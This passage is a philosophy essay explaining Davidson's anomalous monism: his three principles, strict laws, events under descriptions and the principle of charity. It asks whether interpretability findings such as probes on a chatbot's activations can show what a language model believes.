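# Anomalous Monism and Whether Findings About Neural Networks Bear on Belief

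## The question about beliefs, brains and artificial networks

Anomalous monism is a theory in the philosophy of mind that the American philosopher Donald Davidson put forward in his 1970 paper *Mental Events*. It holds that any mental event with physical causes or effects, such as deciding to cross a road, is itself a physical event, but that no strict law (roughly, a law without exceptions) connects mental kinds of event with physical kinds. The first claim is the monism, and the second makes the mental "anomalous", which here means "not falling under law". English-speaking philosophers debated the theory energetically for the last thirty years of the twentieth century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. One question it raises is whether anything researchers find inside a brain or an artificial network could help to show what the person or system believes.

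Suppose somebody planning a drive asks a chatbot about the route, and the reply includes the sentence "The bridge is closed." A researcher with access to the program's inner workings has collected statements on many subjects, some that the chatbot reliably affirms when asked and some that it reliably denies. She has found that one pattern of activity inside the program appears with the statements it affirms and hardly ever with those it denies. She finds the same pattern when she looks at the program's state as it processes the sentence about the bridge.

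This finding could be interpreted in three ways. The researcher may have found the chatbot's belief that the bridge is closed. She may have found something that accompanies affirming a sentence but is not enough to make a belief. Or the finding may have no bearing on belief, and testing thousands more statements would not change that. Now suppose that the chatbot gave the same reply but the pattern were missing. An engineer might suspect that the chatbot did not believe what it said, while a philosopher might answer that the engineer had learned something about the program and nothing about its beliefs. The same puzzle arises when a neuroscientist with a very good scanner studies a person.

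### Attitudes and folk psychology

Believing that the bridge is closed is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Wanting and intending are also propositional attitudes. The attitude and the proposition can vary separately. For example, a driver may believe that the bridge is closed, a resident may want it closed, and a planner may suppose that it is closed to work out the diversions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes like these, and he explains why both the attitude and the proposition matter. A researcher who knows only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system cannot tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". If she knows the whole proposition but not the attitude, she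 cannot tell whether the system has it as a goal or represents it as true.

A real finding, also about a bridge, illustrates the gap. In 2024 researchers isolated a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model's answers returned obsessively to the bridge. Chalmers treats this as a step towards finding the model's concepts, but notes that concepts are not yet propositions. The same feature could be active whether a sentence asserts or denies something about the bridge's colour, length or closure.

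People also have beliefs they are not thinking about. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such beliefs dispositional, and call a judgement that is active at a given moment occurrent.

Davidson identified the mental by a quirk in the grammar of attitude verbs such as "believes". In most sentences, replacing a name with another name for the same thing does not make a true sentence false. If a lorry hit Mill Bridge, and Mill Bridge is the oldest bridge in town, then a lorry hit the oldest bridge in town. After "believes that", the replacement can make a true sentence false. A visitor may believe that Mill Bridge is closed without believing that the oldest bridge in town is closed, because she does not know that they are the same bridge.

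People routinely explain and predict each other's actions by citing beliefs, desires and other attitudes, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Suppose a woman walks towards a bridge, reads a notice, turns round and heads for the ferry. Anyone watching would say that she wanted to reach the far bank and came to believe that the bridge would not get her there. A friend who knew that much could have predicted that she would take the ferry.

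Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs or desires, because the scheme that posits them is false. *In Defence of Folk Psychology*, which rejects this view, compares it to the discovery that there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland expected a completed neuroscience to displace both the principles of folk psychology and the things it posits.

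### Types, tokens and strict laws

Suppose two people pay their rent, one with banknotes and the other by tapping a phone. The two payments are tokens of one type of event, paying rent. A type is a kind that many events can belong to, and a token is a single event that happens at a particular time. Each payment is a physical event, but nobody expects all rent payments to share a physical kind of movement, and someone who hands over the same notes for a bicycle has not paid rent. One can therefore hold that every rent payment is a physical event without holding that paying rent is a physical kind.

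Token identity is the parallel claim about the mind that each particular mental event is a particular physical event, whether or not the kinds match. If the woman at the notice came to believe at ten past five on a Tuesday that the bridge was closed, then on this view that change of belief was a change in her body, presumably in her brain. A physically quite different change may occur in the next person who reads the notice and comes to believe the same thing. Davidson thought that writers on the mind invited confusion between particular events and kinds of events. He quoted Charles Taylor, who had written that there is no ground for identifying mental with physical events unless a given mental event is invariably accompanied by a given brain process. Davidson replied that a single dated event happens only once, so it makes no sense to speak of it as "invariably accompanied" by another. Taylor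 must have been thinking of kinds of events.

The psychophysical laws that Davidson denied would link kinds of events, stating, for example, that whenever a neural event of a certain kind occurs, a belief of a certain kind begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that a strict law has to include every condition that could prevent the effect. A strict law may be probabilistic, so long as nothing more could be cited to explain the cases where the effect fails to appear. "People who read a closure notice come to believe that the bridge is closed" is not strict, because a reader might not know the language, might take the notice for a prank, or might remember seeing it there last year. The generalization holds other things being equal, and no one could list all the other things. Generalizations of this kind are hedged laws.

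### Weights, activations and probes

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the outcome, which is called the unit's activation (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Training sets the weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, using a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. (Engineers call the words and fragments a model predicts "tokens", which is unrelated to the philosophers' use of the word.) A chatbot then gets further training on examples of good replies and on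 people's rankings of its answers.

Once a chatbot is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, while the network computes new activations for every input. Weights and activations together make up the network internals. Chalmers proposes that a network's dispositional attitudes would lie in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations. He also points out that a researcher with access to a network can have close to full knowledge of its computations, whereas nobody has a full record of what a living brain is doing. But the computations are hard to interpret. According to Chalmers, the activations at one stage of Claude 3 Sonnet consist of somewhat over 10,000 numbers for every fragment of text.

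A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. The researcher in the bridge case might run 2,000 statements through the chatbot, half of which it affirms and half of which it denies, and record the activations at one layer for each statement as a list of numbers, a₁ to aₙ. She sets 400 of the statements aside. On the other 1,600, she fits a list of numbers, w₁ to wₙ, and a constant b, so that the sum w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b is positive for as many of the affirmed statements as possible and negative for as many of the denied ones. These fitted numbers are the probe, and fitting them does not change the network's own weights. She then computes the sum for the 400 statements she set aside and counts how often its sign matches the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot affirms half of these, guessing would get about 200 right. A count of 380,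 or 95 per cent, would suggest that the activations carry information about what the chatbot affirms, and that the probe works on statements not used to fit it.

The way the researcher labels the statements determines what the probe detects. She could have sorted them by whether they are true, which is the more usual method and requires her to know the truth beforehand. Even if the probe scores well, the network may not use the information. Millière and Buckner call decoding by itself merely correlational, so a researcher has to intervene in the network to learn more. In their example, if a probe can tell from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the next step is to erase that information and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong.

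Philosophers who write about language models disagree on how much such work matters to belief. The most sceptical view in Millière and Buckner's survey is that ascribing beliefs to these systems is a category error. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that evidence from inside the models gives strong reason to think they have representations, but find it debatable whether these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Cappelen and Dever think no such evidence is needed. They hold that people speak literally when they say a chatbot answers a question, that this description is justified just as it is for a human being, and that answering involves the beliefs and intentions that make it an intelligible act.

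### The shield

Some readers have used Davidson to argue that, since no strict law ties belief to neural kinds, no neural finding can count for or against belief. If they are right, the researcher's pattern cannot be evidence about belief, whatever its details.

In the bridge case the reasoning would go as follows. To get from a fact about a physical kind, a pattern of activation, to a belief, the researcher needs a strict law that whatever has the pattern has the belief, and there is no such law. So the pattern is no evidence that the chatbot believes the bridge is closed, and its absence would be no evidence that the chatbot doesn't. For people this argument looks like good news, since no laboratory could ever show that the woman at the notice had no beliefs, and eliminativists could expect no support from brain science. For machines it would undercut both the enthusiast who reads beliefs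 off activations and the sceptic who inspects the machinery and concludes that it is the wrong sort of thing to believe anything.

Someone could understandably take this from Davidson. He held that descriptions of minds and descriptions of bodies each have their own "proper source of evidence", and that this rules out any tight link between them. The evidence for a person's attitudes is their other attitudes, words and actions, which an interpreter has to fit together into a reasonable whole. Chalmers observes that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas David Lewis, who took up the same problem in 1974, gave his interpreter every physical fact about the person. Davidson himself reasoned from the lack of strict laws to a different conclusion, that mental events are physical, using three principles about causes and laws.

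Davidson's argument against strict laws concerns attitudes such as belief and desire. He noticed that reports of pains and after-images lack the grammatical feature he used to identify the mental. His formal test still counts them as mental, but only through a loophole that admits nearly everything. If two stars collide just as Jones notices a pencil rolling across his desk, the collision counts as a mental event because it can be described by mentioning what Jones noticed. Davidson accepted this because he thought a few extra admissions could not harm the claim that all mental events are physical. His argument against strict laws, however, rests on rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why pains and tickles fall outside it. Wanting to practise law and believing that this requires a degree can together justify applying to law school, but a tickle has no propositional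 content and so cannot be part of a justification. Whether a network could be in pain is therefore a separate question from whether the argument applies to its beliefs.

Davidson was also writing about people. The subjects of the attitude verbs in his paper are people, and he held that the slack between the mental and the physical is essential "as long as we conceive of ...".

The phrase "count for or against belief" covers at least three different questions, about people and about machines.

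- The existence question: does this system have any beliefs at all?
- The content question: given that it has beliefs, which ones does it have?
- The location question: which physical event or state in the system is a given belief or change of belief?

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the next. Someone who is certain that the chatbot has beliefs may still wonder whether it believes anything about the bridge. The woman's friend knows that she believed the notice but has no idea which change in her brain was her believing it.

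## How Davidson reasons from three principles to the identity of mental and physical events

If the argument of *Mental Events* is sound, the woman's friend can be certain that when the woman came to believe the notice, that mental event was also a physical event, even though the friend knows nothing about neurons. Davidson started from three principles that seem to contradict one another.

- Causal interaction: at least some mental events have physical causes or physical effects.
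- The cause-law principle: wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. (Davidson called this the "Principle of the Nomological Character of Causality"; "nomological" means "to do with laws".)
- The anomalism of the mental: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson illustrated causal interaction with the sinking of the German battleship Bismarck. Whoever sank her must have moved his body, and mental events such as perceptions, calculations and decisions caused that movement. In perception, physical events cause mental ones. If a man sees that a ship is approaching, the ship's approach has caused him to believe that it is approaching.

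Suppose Ana looks up from her desk, sees rain on the window and comes to believe that it is raining. The rain caused her change of belief, so by the cause-law principle a strict law covers the two events. The obvious candidate is a law that whenever rain falls in front of a person, she comes to believe it is raining. But that law would link a physical kind with a mental kind, and by the third principle no such law is strict. It seems that one of the principles must be given up, but Davidson pointed out that they do not formally contradict one another, and he thought he could keep all three.

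In 1970 Davidson assumed the first two principles and argued only for the third, so he described his proof of the identity as conditional. He admitted that readers might find even his argument for the third principle less than conclusive.

### What a strict law has to be

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notation, a strict law covering a cause and its effect has the form (C₁ & D₁) → D₂, where D₁ describes the cause, D₂ describes the effect, and C₁ states the standing conditions. For a match, D₁ might be "someone strikes it", D₂ "it lights", and C₁ "it is dry and there is oxygen". This generalization is not strict, because a gust of wind or a bucket of water could still prevent the flame. Listing everything that could interfere, and specifying exactly how dry the match is and how hard it is struck, would soon require describing temperatures, pressures and molecules instead of matches.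 The resulting strict law could still be probabilistic, giving the flame a chance of 0.7, for example.

According to the entry on anomalous monism in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*, a strict law in Davidson's sense must belong to a theory that is closed and comprehensive. A theory is closed if nothing outside it causes the events it deals with, and comprehensive if its laws are enough to account for all of those events. "All men are mortal" has no exceptions, but it is not a strict law, because it does not belong to such a theory. Only a completed fundamental physics, which nobody yet has, is a plausible candidate for such a theory.

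It follows from the principle of causal interaction that psychology is not a closed system, since physical events affect minds. The generalization "Someone who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining takes an umbrella" fails if she faints on the way to the umbrella stand, and no list of further beliefs and desires would cover the fainting. So there are no strict laws in purely mental terms, and any strict law about the mind would have to mix mental and physical terms.

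Davidson rejected strict laws that mix mental and physical terms because of the rational constraints on ascribing attitudes. But he also classified rough generalizations in a way that would rule out such laws without any argument. He called a generalization homonomic if it can be sharpened in its own vocabulary, and heteronomic if it can be sharpened only by switching to a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* objects that this leaves out generalizations that could be sharpened by keeping their own vocabulary and adding terms from a second. A strict psychophysical law would be a generalization sharpened in this way. If the classification were exhaustive, the third principle would be true by definition, so the case for it has to rest on the argument about rationality.

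### One event under many descriptions

Davidson reconciled the principles by distinguishing how causation and laws apply to events. Causation holds between particular events, however they are described. A law is a general statement ("laws are linguistic", he wrote), so it covers an event only under some description.

Suppose a bomb's explosion causes a bridge to collapse, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. Then it is true that the most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, although this would not help anyone understand why the bridge fell, and there is no law that newsworthy events bring down bridges. If a law covers the explosion, it does so under another description, perhaps one that mentions pressure and the strength of steel.

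This way of talking requires events to be particular things, as people are. In one of Davidson's examples, the death of Scott was the same event as the death of the author of *Waverley*, just as Scott was the same person as the author of *Waverley*. An event is physical if a description in purely physical vocabulary picks it out, and mental if a description using an attitude verb such as "believes" or "notices" does. These definitions allow one event to have both kinds of description.

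The cause-law principle then requires only that a strict law cover a cause and its effect under some descriptions, which need not be the ones used in the causal statement. For example, "The rain caused Ana to believe that it was raining" can be true even though no strict law mentions belief.

The philosopher Manuel de Pinedo has objected that this leaves nobody in a position to assert the identity, because the mental and physical vocabularies are governed by different standards and there is no third vocabulary in which to say that one event falls under both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if an identity needed strict laws joining the two vocabularies, people would also have to give up ordinary identities, such as the one between an explosion and the day's biggest story. The reply seems right, but it shows only that an identity across vocabularies makes sense. It gives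 no reason to think that any particular one is true, which is why Davidson needed his three principles.

### The derivation

Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rain at the window (p) caused Ana's coming to believe that it was raining (m).
2. So there is a strict law of the form (C₁ & D₁) → D₂, where D₁ is true of p and D₂ is true of m.
3. D₂ cannot be "coming to believe that it is raining", or any other mental description, because no strict law uses mental terms.
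4. So m has a description that is not mental.
5. Only physics promises a closed system of strict laws, so that description is physical.
6. An event with a physical description is a physical event. So m is a physical event.

The same steps work when the mental event is the cause, as when Ana decides to shut the window and her arm rises. The argument uses the lack of psychophysical laws as a premise, though one might expect that lack to count against identifying the mental with the physical. If a strict law did connect rain with belief, step 3 would fail, and the argument would not rule out that Ana's change of belief had only a mental description.

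The conclusion covers only mental events with physical causes or effects. Davidson thought all mental events probably had them, perhaps by way of other mental events, but did not try to prove it. He also said that the theory does not cover states, if states are not events. Ana's coming to believe something at ten past four is an event, but her still believing it at five is a state, as is a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France. This limits what the argument can contribute to the location question, since much of what people ordinarily mean by "her beliefs" is not a set of events.

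### Identity without correlations

Earlier identity theorists had expected to need evidence of correlations between mental and physical states. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whom Davidson quotes, held that if pain is a certain brain state, the two must always occur together, so any observation that supports the identity must also support the correlation. Kim built this requirement into his account of events, on which two descriptions pick out one event only if they ascribe the same property to the same thing. Ana's coming to believe something and a change in her neurons could then be one event only if the two properties were the same, and so always occurred together. For Davidson, events are particulars that can have any number of properties, so identifying a mental event with a physical one implies nothing about what happens on other occasions.

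To show that the question about laws is separate from the question about identity, he classified theories of mind by their answers to both.

| | There are psychophysical laws | There are no psychophysical laws |
|---|---|---|
| Mental events are physical events | Nomological monism (most materialists) | Anomalous monism (Davidson) |
| Mental events are not physical events | Nomological dualism (parallelism, interactionism, epiphenomenalism) | Anomalous dualism (Descartes) |

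Parallelists think that mental and physical events correspond without affecting each other, interactionists think that each kind causes the other, and epiphenomenalists think that physical events cause mental ones but not the reverse. Davidson called his own monism "bland." He accepted that the mental depends on the physical, but he did not accept that physical science can explain mental events as a class, and he saw no justification for saying that conceiving *The Art of Fugue* was nothing but a neural event.

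Descartes, a dualist, could have accepted each of the three principles on its own, but together they commit him to monism. He agreed that minds and bodies act on each other, and he would have welcomed the absence of laws for predicting free decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Davidson's argument with one that David Lewis published in 1966, which Davidson cites. Lewis defined kinds of mental state by their typical causes and effects, including bodily behaviour, and assumed that any physical event with an explanation has a physical one. He concluded that mental kinds are physical kinds. Descartes would have rejected both of Lewis's premises.

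Davidson's premises are not supposed to rest on experiment, so neither is his conclusion. For the same reason, the conclusion does not identify which physical event Ana's change of belief was. Step 4 establishes that the event has some non-mental description without supplying it, just as a customer can know that a registered parcel has a tracking number without knowing the number. Davidson thought people were in the same position with ordinary causes. Someone who strikes a match knows from a rough generalization about matches that the striking lit it, but could not state the exact law.

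So a neuroscientist who searched Ana's brain and found nothing that matched her change of belief would not have refuted Davidson. Even if the search fully succeeded, it would not make beliefs predictable as beliefs. Davidson held that even if every mental event is identical to a physical one, someone could know the whole physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described as mental.

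### Does every cause need a strict law?

If the cause-law principle is false, step 2 of the derivation fails. In 1971 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that people confidently identify causes while knowing that the matching generalization is false. They know, for example, that striking this match lit it, and also that plenty of struck matches don't light. Davidson's distinction between events and descriptions answers this objection, since the law that covers the match need not mention matches. But his answer makes it more pressing to explain why we should believe there is always a covering law, since nobody can produce one and the sciences seem to do well without them.

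Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has objected that if causes among the smallest particles do not determine their effects, as quantum physics suggests, there seem to be no strict laws covering them. This objection fails against Davidson because he allowed strict laws to be probabilistic. Her more general complaint is harder to answer. In a reply to critics, she complained that people are too attached to the picture of a single world governed everywhere by laws, and that this attachment sways scientific decisions that should depend on evidence alone. Someone who shares that suspicion will want an argument that there are strict laws behind every cause, and allowing those laws to be probabilistic does not provide one.

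John McDowell suspected that the principle was a leftover from David Hume. Hume thought that people only ever experience one event following another, and that a regularity has to be added before they can speak of one causing the other. McDowell compared this with the idea that thinking consists in applying concepts to concept-free experience, which Davidson had attacked as a dogma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Davidson's defence of the principle does not depend on what people can experience, and that he never offered to define causation by laws, claiming only that there is a law wherever there is a cause.

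McDowell also denied that a materialist needs the principle. Substances, unlike events, are made of stuff, so a person could consist entirely of matter even if some events in her life had no description in physics. This position is attractive, but if Ana's change of belief has no precise place in the physical world, it is hard to say how rain, which does, could cause it. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put much the same question to Descartes.

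Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, doubts an earlier step, the move from everyday explanations to statements that one event caused another. In her example, Mary and Jane both deliberately leave a question unanswered, and both think that it is stupid and that stupid questions should get no answer. Mary keeps quiet for that reason, but Jane keeps quiet because Jack is in the room, and she never joins a discussion when he is there. "She didn't answer because she thought it was a stupid question" is true only of Mary, and Hornsby agrees with Davidson that this "because" is causal. But Mary's not answering does not seem to be an event, so there is nothing for a strict law to cover. Even where an action is an event, Hornsby doubts that the "because" can be turned into a claim that an event of having a reason caused it. Davidson needs only some mental events to have physical causes or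 effects, and perception may provide them even if Hornsby is right about reasons. Her objection would then reduce the number of cases the argument covers.

Davidson first defended the cause-law principle in 1995, in reply to C. J. Ducasse. In 1926 Ducasse had defined the cause of an event, without mentioning laws, as the only change in its immediate surroundings just before it. Davidson asked what counts as a change. Nelson Goodman had invented the predicates "grue" and "bleen" to challenge theories of induction. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2020, or is otherwise blue, and "bleen" swaps the colours. A green object can therefore go from grue to bleen while staying green. Davidson argued that explaining why this is not a real change means appealing to the predicates that support sound predictions from past cases, and that these are the predicates that appear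 in laws. He concluded that the notion of change, and hence of cause, depends on the notion of law. He added that what counts as a change varies with the theory, since steady motion needed a cause in Aristotle's physics but not in Newton's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument does not require strict laws. "Green" passes Davidson's test and "grue" fails it, even though everyday generalizations containing "green" have many exceptions. Laws that allow exceptions would therefore be enough to distinguish real changes from sham ones.

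Davidson accepted that hedged generalizations can link physical and mental kinds. If causation requires only a hedged law, then "other things being equal, people who see rain come to believe that it is raining" may be the only law Ana's case needs. That law uses the mental description of her change of belief, so there would be no need to look for another description. Davidson's monism depends on the law being strict, and the 1995 defence does not establish that it must be.

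### From "not mental" to "physical"

If the cause-law principle is true, step 4 yields a non-mental description, which step 5 identifies as physical. For step 5, Davidson relied on causal closure, the thesis that every physical event has a physical explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Davidson could not assume causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a physical explanation, without undermining his argument. If Ana decides to shut the window and her arm rises, closure guarantees that the rising has a physical explanation. Then either her decision is itself physical, which is Davidson's conclusion and makes his third principle unnecessary, or the rising has two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical. The full argument would be needed only against a dualist who accepts double causes. Descartes did not accept them, because he held that the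 decision explains the arm's rising and physics cannot. Assuming closure therefore simply assumes that he was wrong.

Without closure, it is unclear why the description should belong to physics, since chemistry and biology also have vocabularies that are not mental. Davidson sometimes treated "physical" as meaning whatever appears in strict laws, but that would exclude mental terms from those laws by definition, when he was supposed to be arguing for their exclusion. Steven Yalowitz, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has suggested a way round this that uses Davidson's later remarks about causal concepts. If every term defined by causes and effects is unfit for strict laws, and all the special sciences use such terms, then only physics is left as a source of strict laws. But Davidson repeatedly asserted the first of these claims without arguing for it.

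Without closure, the argument would still show that Ana's change of belief is not purely mental, provided that its other premises hold, because the change has some further character by which strict laws apply to it. Descartes could not accept even this weaker conclusion.

### How large is the physical event?

In 1970 Davidson held that physical vocabulary alone could uniquely pick out every mental event. Several critics found this hard to believe. The philosopher Drew Leder doubted that anyone could assign a train of reasoning the exact place and time that a physical description requires. Repaying a debt is similarly hard to locate, because it is unclear whether it begins when the debtor reaches for her wallet and whether it includes the hand that receives the money.

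Davidson changed his position in 1999, in a volume of essays on his work that also contained Hornsby's. He now said that under a strict law, whenever forces and matter have a certain distribution across a field of a certain size, another such distribution follows. The regions involved would be far larger than the agent or her action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In everyday causal statements, speakers mention the factor that interests them, such as the rain. A strict law has to include every factor, because anything left out might have interfered. If no influence travels faster than light, a strict law that predicts what happens in Ana's head one second from now has to cover everything within 300,000 kilometres of her, which is most of the way to the Moon.

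So Davidson gave up the claim that each mental event has a physical description of its own, and claimed only that "some physical description applies to each mental event". According to the encyclopedia, his critics have largely overlooked this change, and the weaker claim may have very little content. For example, "occurring in the Milky Way" is a physical description of somebody's thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and a dualist might accept that it applies.

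A further difficulty arises because Davidson had by this time replaced his early view, that events are identical when they have the same causes and effects, with the view that they are identical when they occupy the same place and time. By that test, a distribution of matter that includes the street and the clouds is not the same event as a change in Ana. Her change of belief may be part of the larger event, but a part is not identical with the whole. The 1970 argument seemed to guarantee one particular physical event, presumably in Ana's head, for a neuroscientist to look for. After 1999 it guarantees only that her change of belief falls somewhere within what the laws of physics describe.

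## Davidson's case that rational constraints rule out strict psychophysical laws

Davidson's derivation needs the premise that no strict law mentions belief, and he argued for it in the middle part of *Mental Events*. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints that paper next to *Psychology as Philosophy*, a 1971 talk that fills in some steps the earlier paper covers only briefly.

### Life on Mars

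Davidson began with the attempt to define mental terms by behaviour, which most philosophers had already given up. Suppose someone tries to say, without using any mental words, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. They might start by saying that when he hears the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" he makes the sound "Yes". But a man who knew no English could do that, so the definition must add that he understands the question. He might also make the sound by accident, so it must add that he makes it intentionally, as an answer. If he likes teasing people, it must also add that he wants to tell the truth. Each of these additions uses another mental term.

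Davidson thought that even if someone found a behavioural description that fitted exactly the people who believe there is life on Mars, nothing could reasonably persuade us that she had found it. He did not deny that such a description might exist. If only finitely many people ever hold the belief, a physical description of each of them, joined by "or", would fit them all, but he denied that any such match would be a law.

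Davidson offered these remarks only as hints, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains why they can't be more than that. A reductionist could write out a very detailed definition and challenge everyone else to find a counterexample, and nothing said so far explains why there must be one.

### Emeralds and emerires

A law supports claims about what would happen in cases that never arose, and its instances give us reason to expect further instances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives an example of a true generalization that is not a law. Suppose that everything red in a certain room is edible, because the only red things in it are tomatoes and cherries. It does not follow that a green book in the room would be edible if it were red.

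Some generalizations get no support from their instances, as Goodman's "grue" shows. With its cut-off date moved to midnight tonight, "grue" applies to green things examined before then and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second implies that emeralds first examined tomorrow will be blue, which no reasonable person expects.

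Goodman blamed the predicate "grue" for the fact that "All emeralds are grue" is not lawlike, but Davidson blamed its pairing with "emerald". He defined an emerire as an emerald if someone examines it before midnight and otherwise a sapphire. Since emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, all emerires are grue, and he considered this statement lawlike. Goodman objected that green emeralds seen today are no evidence about the colour of other stones seen tomorrow. Davidson replied (his own example used emeralds and roses) that this assumes an observer who sees green and then consults the clock. If a change in her eyes at midnight were going to make blue things look green, she could recognize grue things by sight without knowing the time.

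Davidson thus held that people know which predicates suit each other before they know whether the evidence supports a connection between them. He suggested that mental and physical predicates are badly matched, as "emerald" and "grue" are, but immediately qualified the comparison. Grue emeralds observed before midnight give no reason to expect others after midnight, but if a certain mental event has usually accompanied a certain physical one, that is often a good reason to expect it to do so again. The grue example shows how two predicates can be badly matched, but Davidson still had to show that this is true of "believes there is life on Mars" and some neural predicate.

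### Three rods

Davidson's argument next relies on his distinction between homonomic generalizations, which can be made precise in their own vocabulary, and heteronomic ones, which cannot. "Water boils at 100 degrees" is homonomic. It fails on a mountain, but a physicist can correct it by adding air pressure, dissolved salt, and so on, all within the vocabulary of physics. In *Psychology as Philosophy* Davidson contrasted a law of falling bodies with the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. Before dropping a weight, we can check for air and we know how to allow for it. We can't check in the same way that no other desire will override the man's desire for the omelette, since often the best sign that one did is that he didn't eat it.

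Davidson thought that a generalization can be sharpened without limit only if its concepts belong to a theory with strong constitutive principles. These are principles that have to hold for the concepts to apply to anything. His example was length. Call the first principle L:

- L: if x is longer than y, and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z.

L is true of "later than" and "warmer than" as well, so length also needs some test that ties it to observation. One could be M:

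- M: if x sticks out beyond y when they lie side by side with one end level, then x is longer than y.

Suppose that rod a sticks out beyond rod b, b beyond c, and c beyond a. By M, a is longer than b and b is longer than c, so by L, a is longer than c. But by M, c is also longer than a, and no two things can each be longer than the other. No one could assign the rods lengths in centimetres either, because a's number would have to be greater than b's, b's greater than c's, and c's greater than a's.

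We could say that L is false, but then we would have no use for the concept of length. We could say that M is the wrong test, but then it becomes unclear what we meant by calling one thing longer than another. Or we could say that the rods are not rigid, as a carpenter surely would, suspecting that damp had got into the wood between comparisons. Davidson thought it a mistake to suppose that the observation forces any one of these answers on us. The principles depend on one another, and together they partly constitute the idea of a system of rigid objects.

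### Preferences that go round in a circle

Davidson did not think he could say clearly what should convince us that someone prefers a pear to a plum, a plum to a fig, and a fig to a pear, all at the same time. He also argued from how belief is measured. In the 1920s, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had shown how to work out a person's degrees of belief from her choices. Suppose one gamble gives her $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and another reverses the prizes. If she doesn't care which gamble she gets, she thinks rain is as likely as not. We can then put numbers on her other beliefs and her desires, but only if her choices as a whole fit a demanding pattern. So we have to assume a whole theory to assign her even one degree of belief, just as we do to assign a length to a rod.

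Davidson tested theories of this sort with Merrill Carlsmith. Over several sessions, their subjects chose repeatedly between every pair in a small set of options. The options were too complicated for subjects to remember their earlier choices, and the experimenters paid out only at the end so that nobody could learn from rewards. Circular preferences steadily disappeared, and after six sessions all the subjects were close to perfectly consistent. When Davidson pooled each person's choices and counted the option chosen more often as the one really preferred, hardly any inconsistencies remained, even from the early sessions.

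He found no formal theory that could explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology. He concluded that an observer easily finds a consistent pattern in people's choices, writes off the exceptions as slips, and must find a good deal of consistency to speak of preferences at all. A critic could say that the theory's predictions had failed and that Davidson then made it unfalsifiable. The experiment does not settle which reading is right. It shows that charitable interpretation comes easily, but the claim that we cannot do without it depends on the argument about what preferences are.

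### Charity and the pattern of attitudes

That argument is clearest for language. A linguist among people whose language nobody has translated can perhaps tell which sentences a man holds true, but he holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and she knows neither. According to Davidson, she can interpret him only by assuming that he is mostly consistent and mostly right by her own lights, an assumption known as the principle of charity. If he says "Gavagai" when rabbits run past, she tries "There's a rabbit", which assumes that he can recognize a rabbit. In Davidson's phrase, the interpreter looks for a theory that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good."

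Davidson thought interpreters had no choice but to follow the principle of charity. Someone can have false beliefs about bridges only if he also has many true beliefs that make bridges his subject. If a man seemed to think that bridges are edible, sleep at night and have nothing to do with crossing anything, we would reasonably conclude that he has no beliefs about bridges and that we have misunderstood his word.

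The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of the principle of charity. On the stronger reading, an interpreter should interpret the speaker as agreeing with her as much as possible. On the weaker one, she should minimize the errors she attributes to the speaker but cannot explain. For example, a man using last year's timetable may be wrong about every train, and an interpreter who knows about the timetable should attribute those errors to him. The weaker reading is more plausible, and it still rules out anyone being mostly irrational.

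Charity goes with holism, the claim that attitudes come only in groups. A man reaching for an apple may believe that he is taking the best one in the box or the largest. If the largest is the best, his hand moves the same way in either case, and only his other attitudes determine which he believes. Assigning a length also depends on a theory of lengths, but Davidson added that an attitude gets its very content from its place in the pattern of attitudes. Nothing counts as having attitudes unless they form a largely rational pattern. Davidson called this standard the constitutive ideal of rationality, and it therefore "partly controls each phase" of an interpreter's theory of someone.

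### Why the interpreter must stay ready to revise

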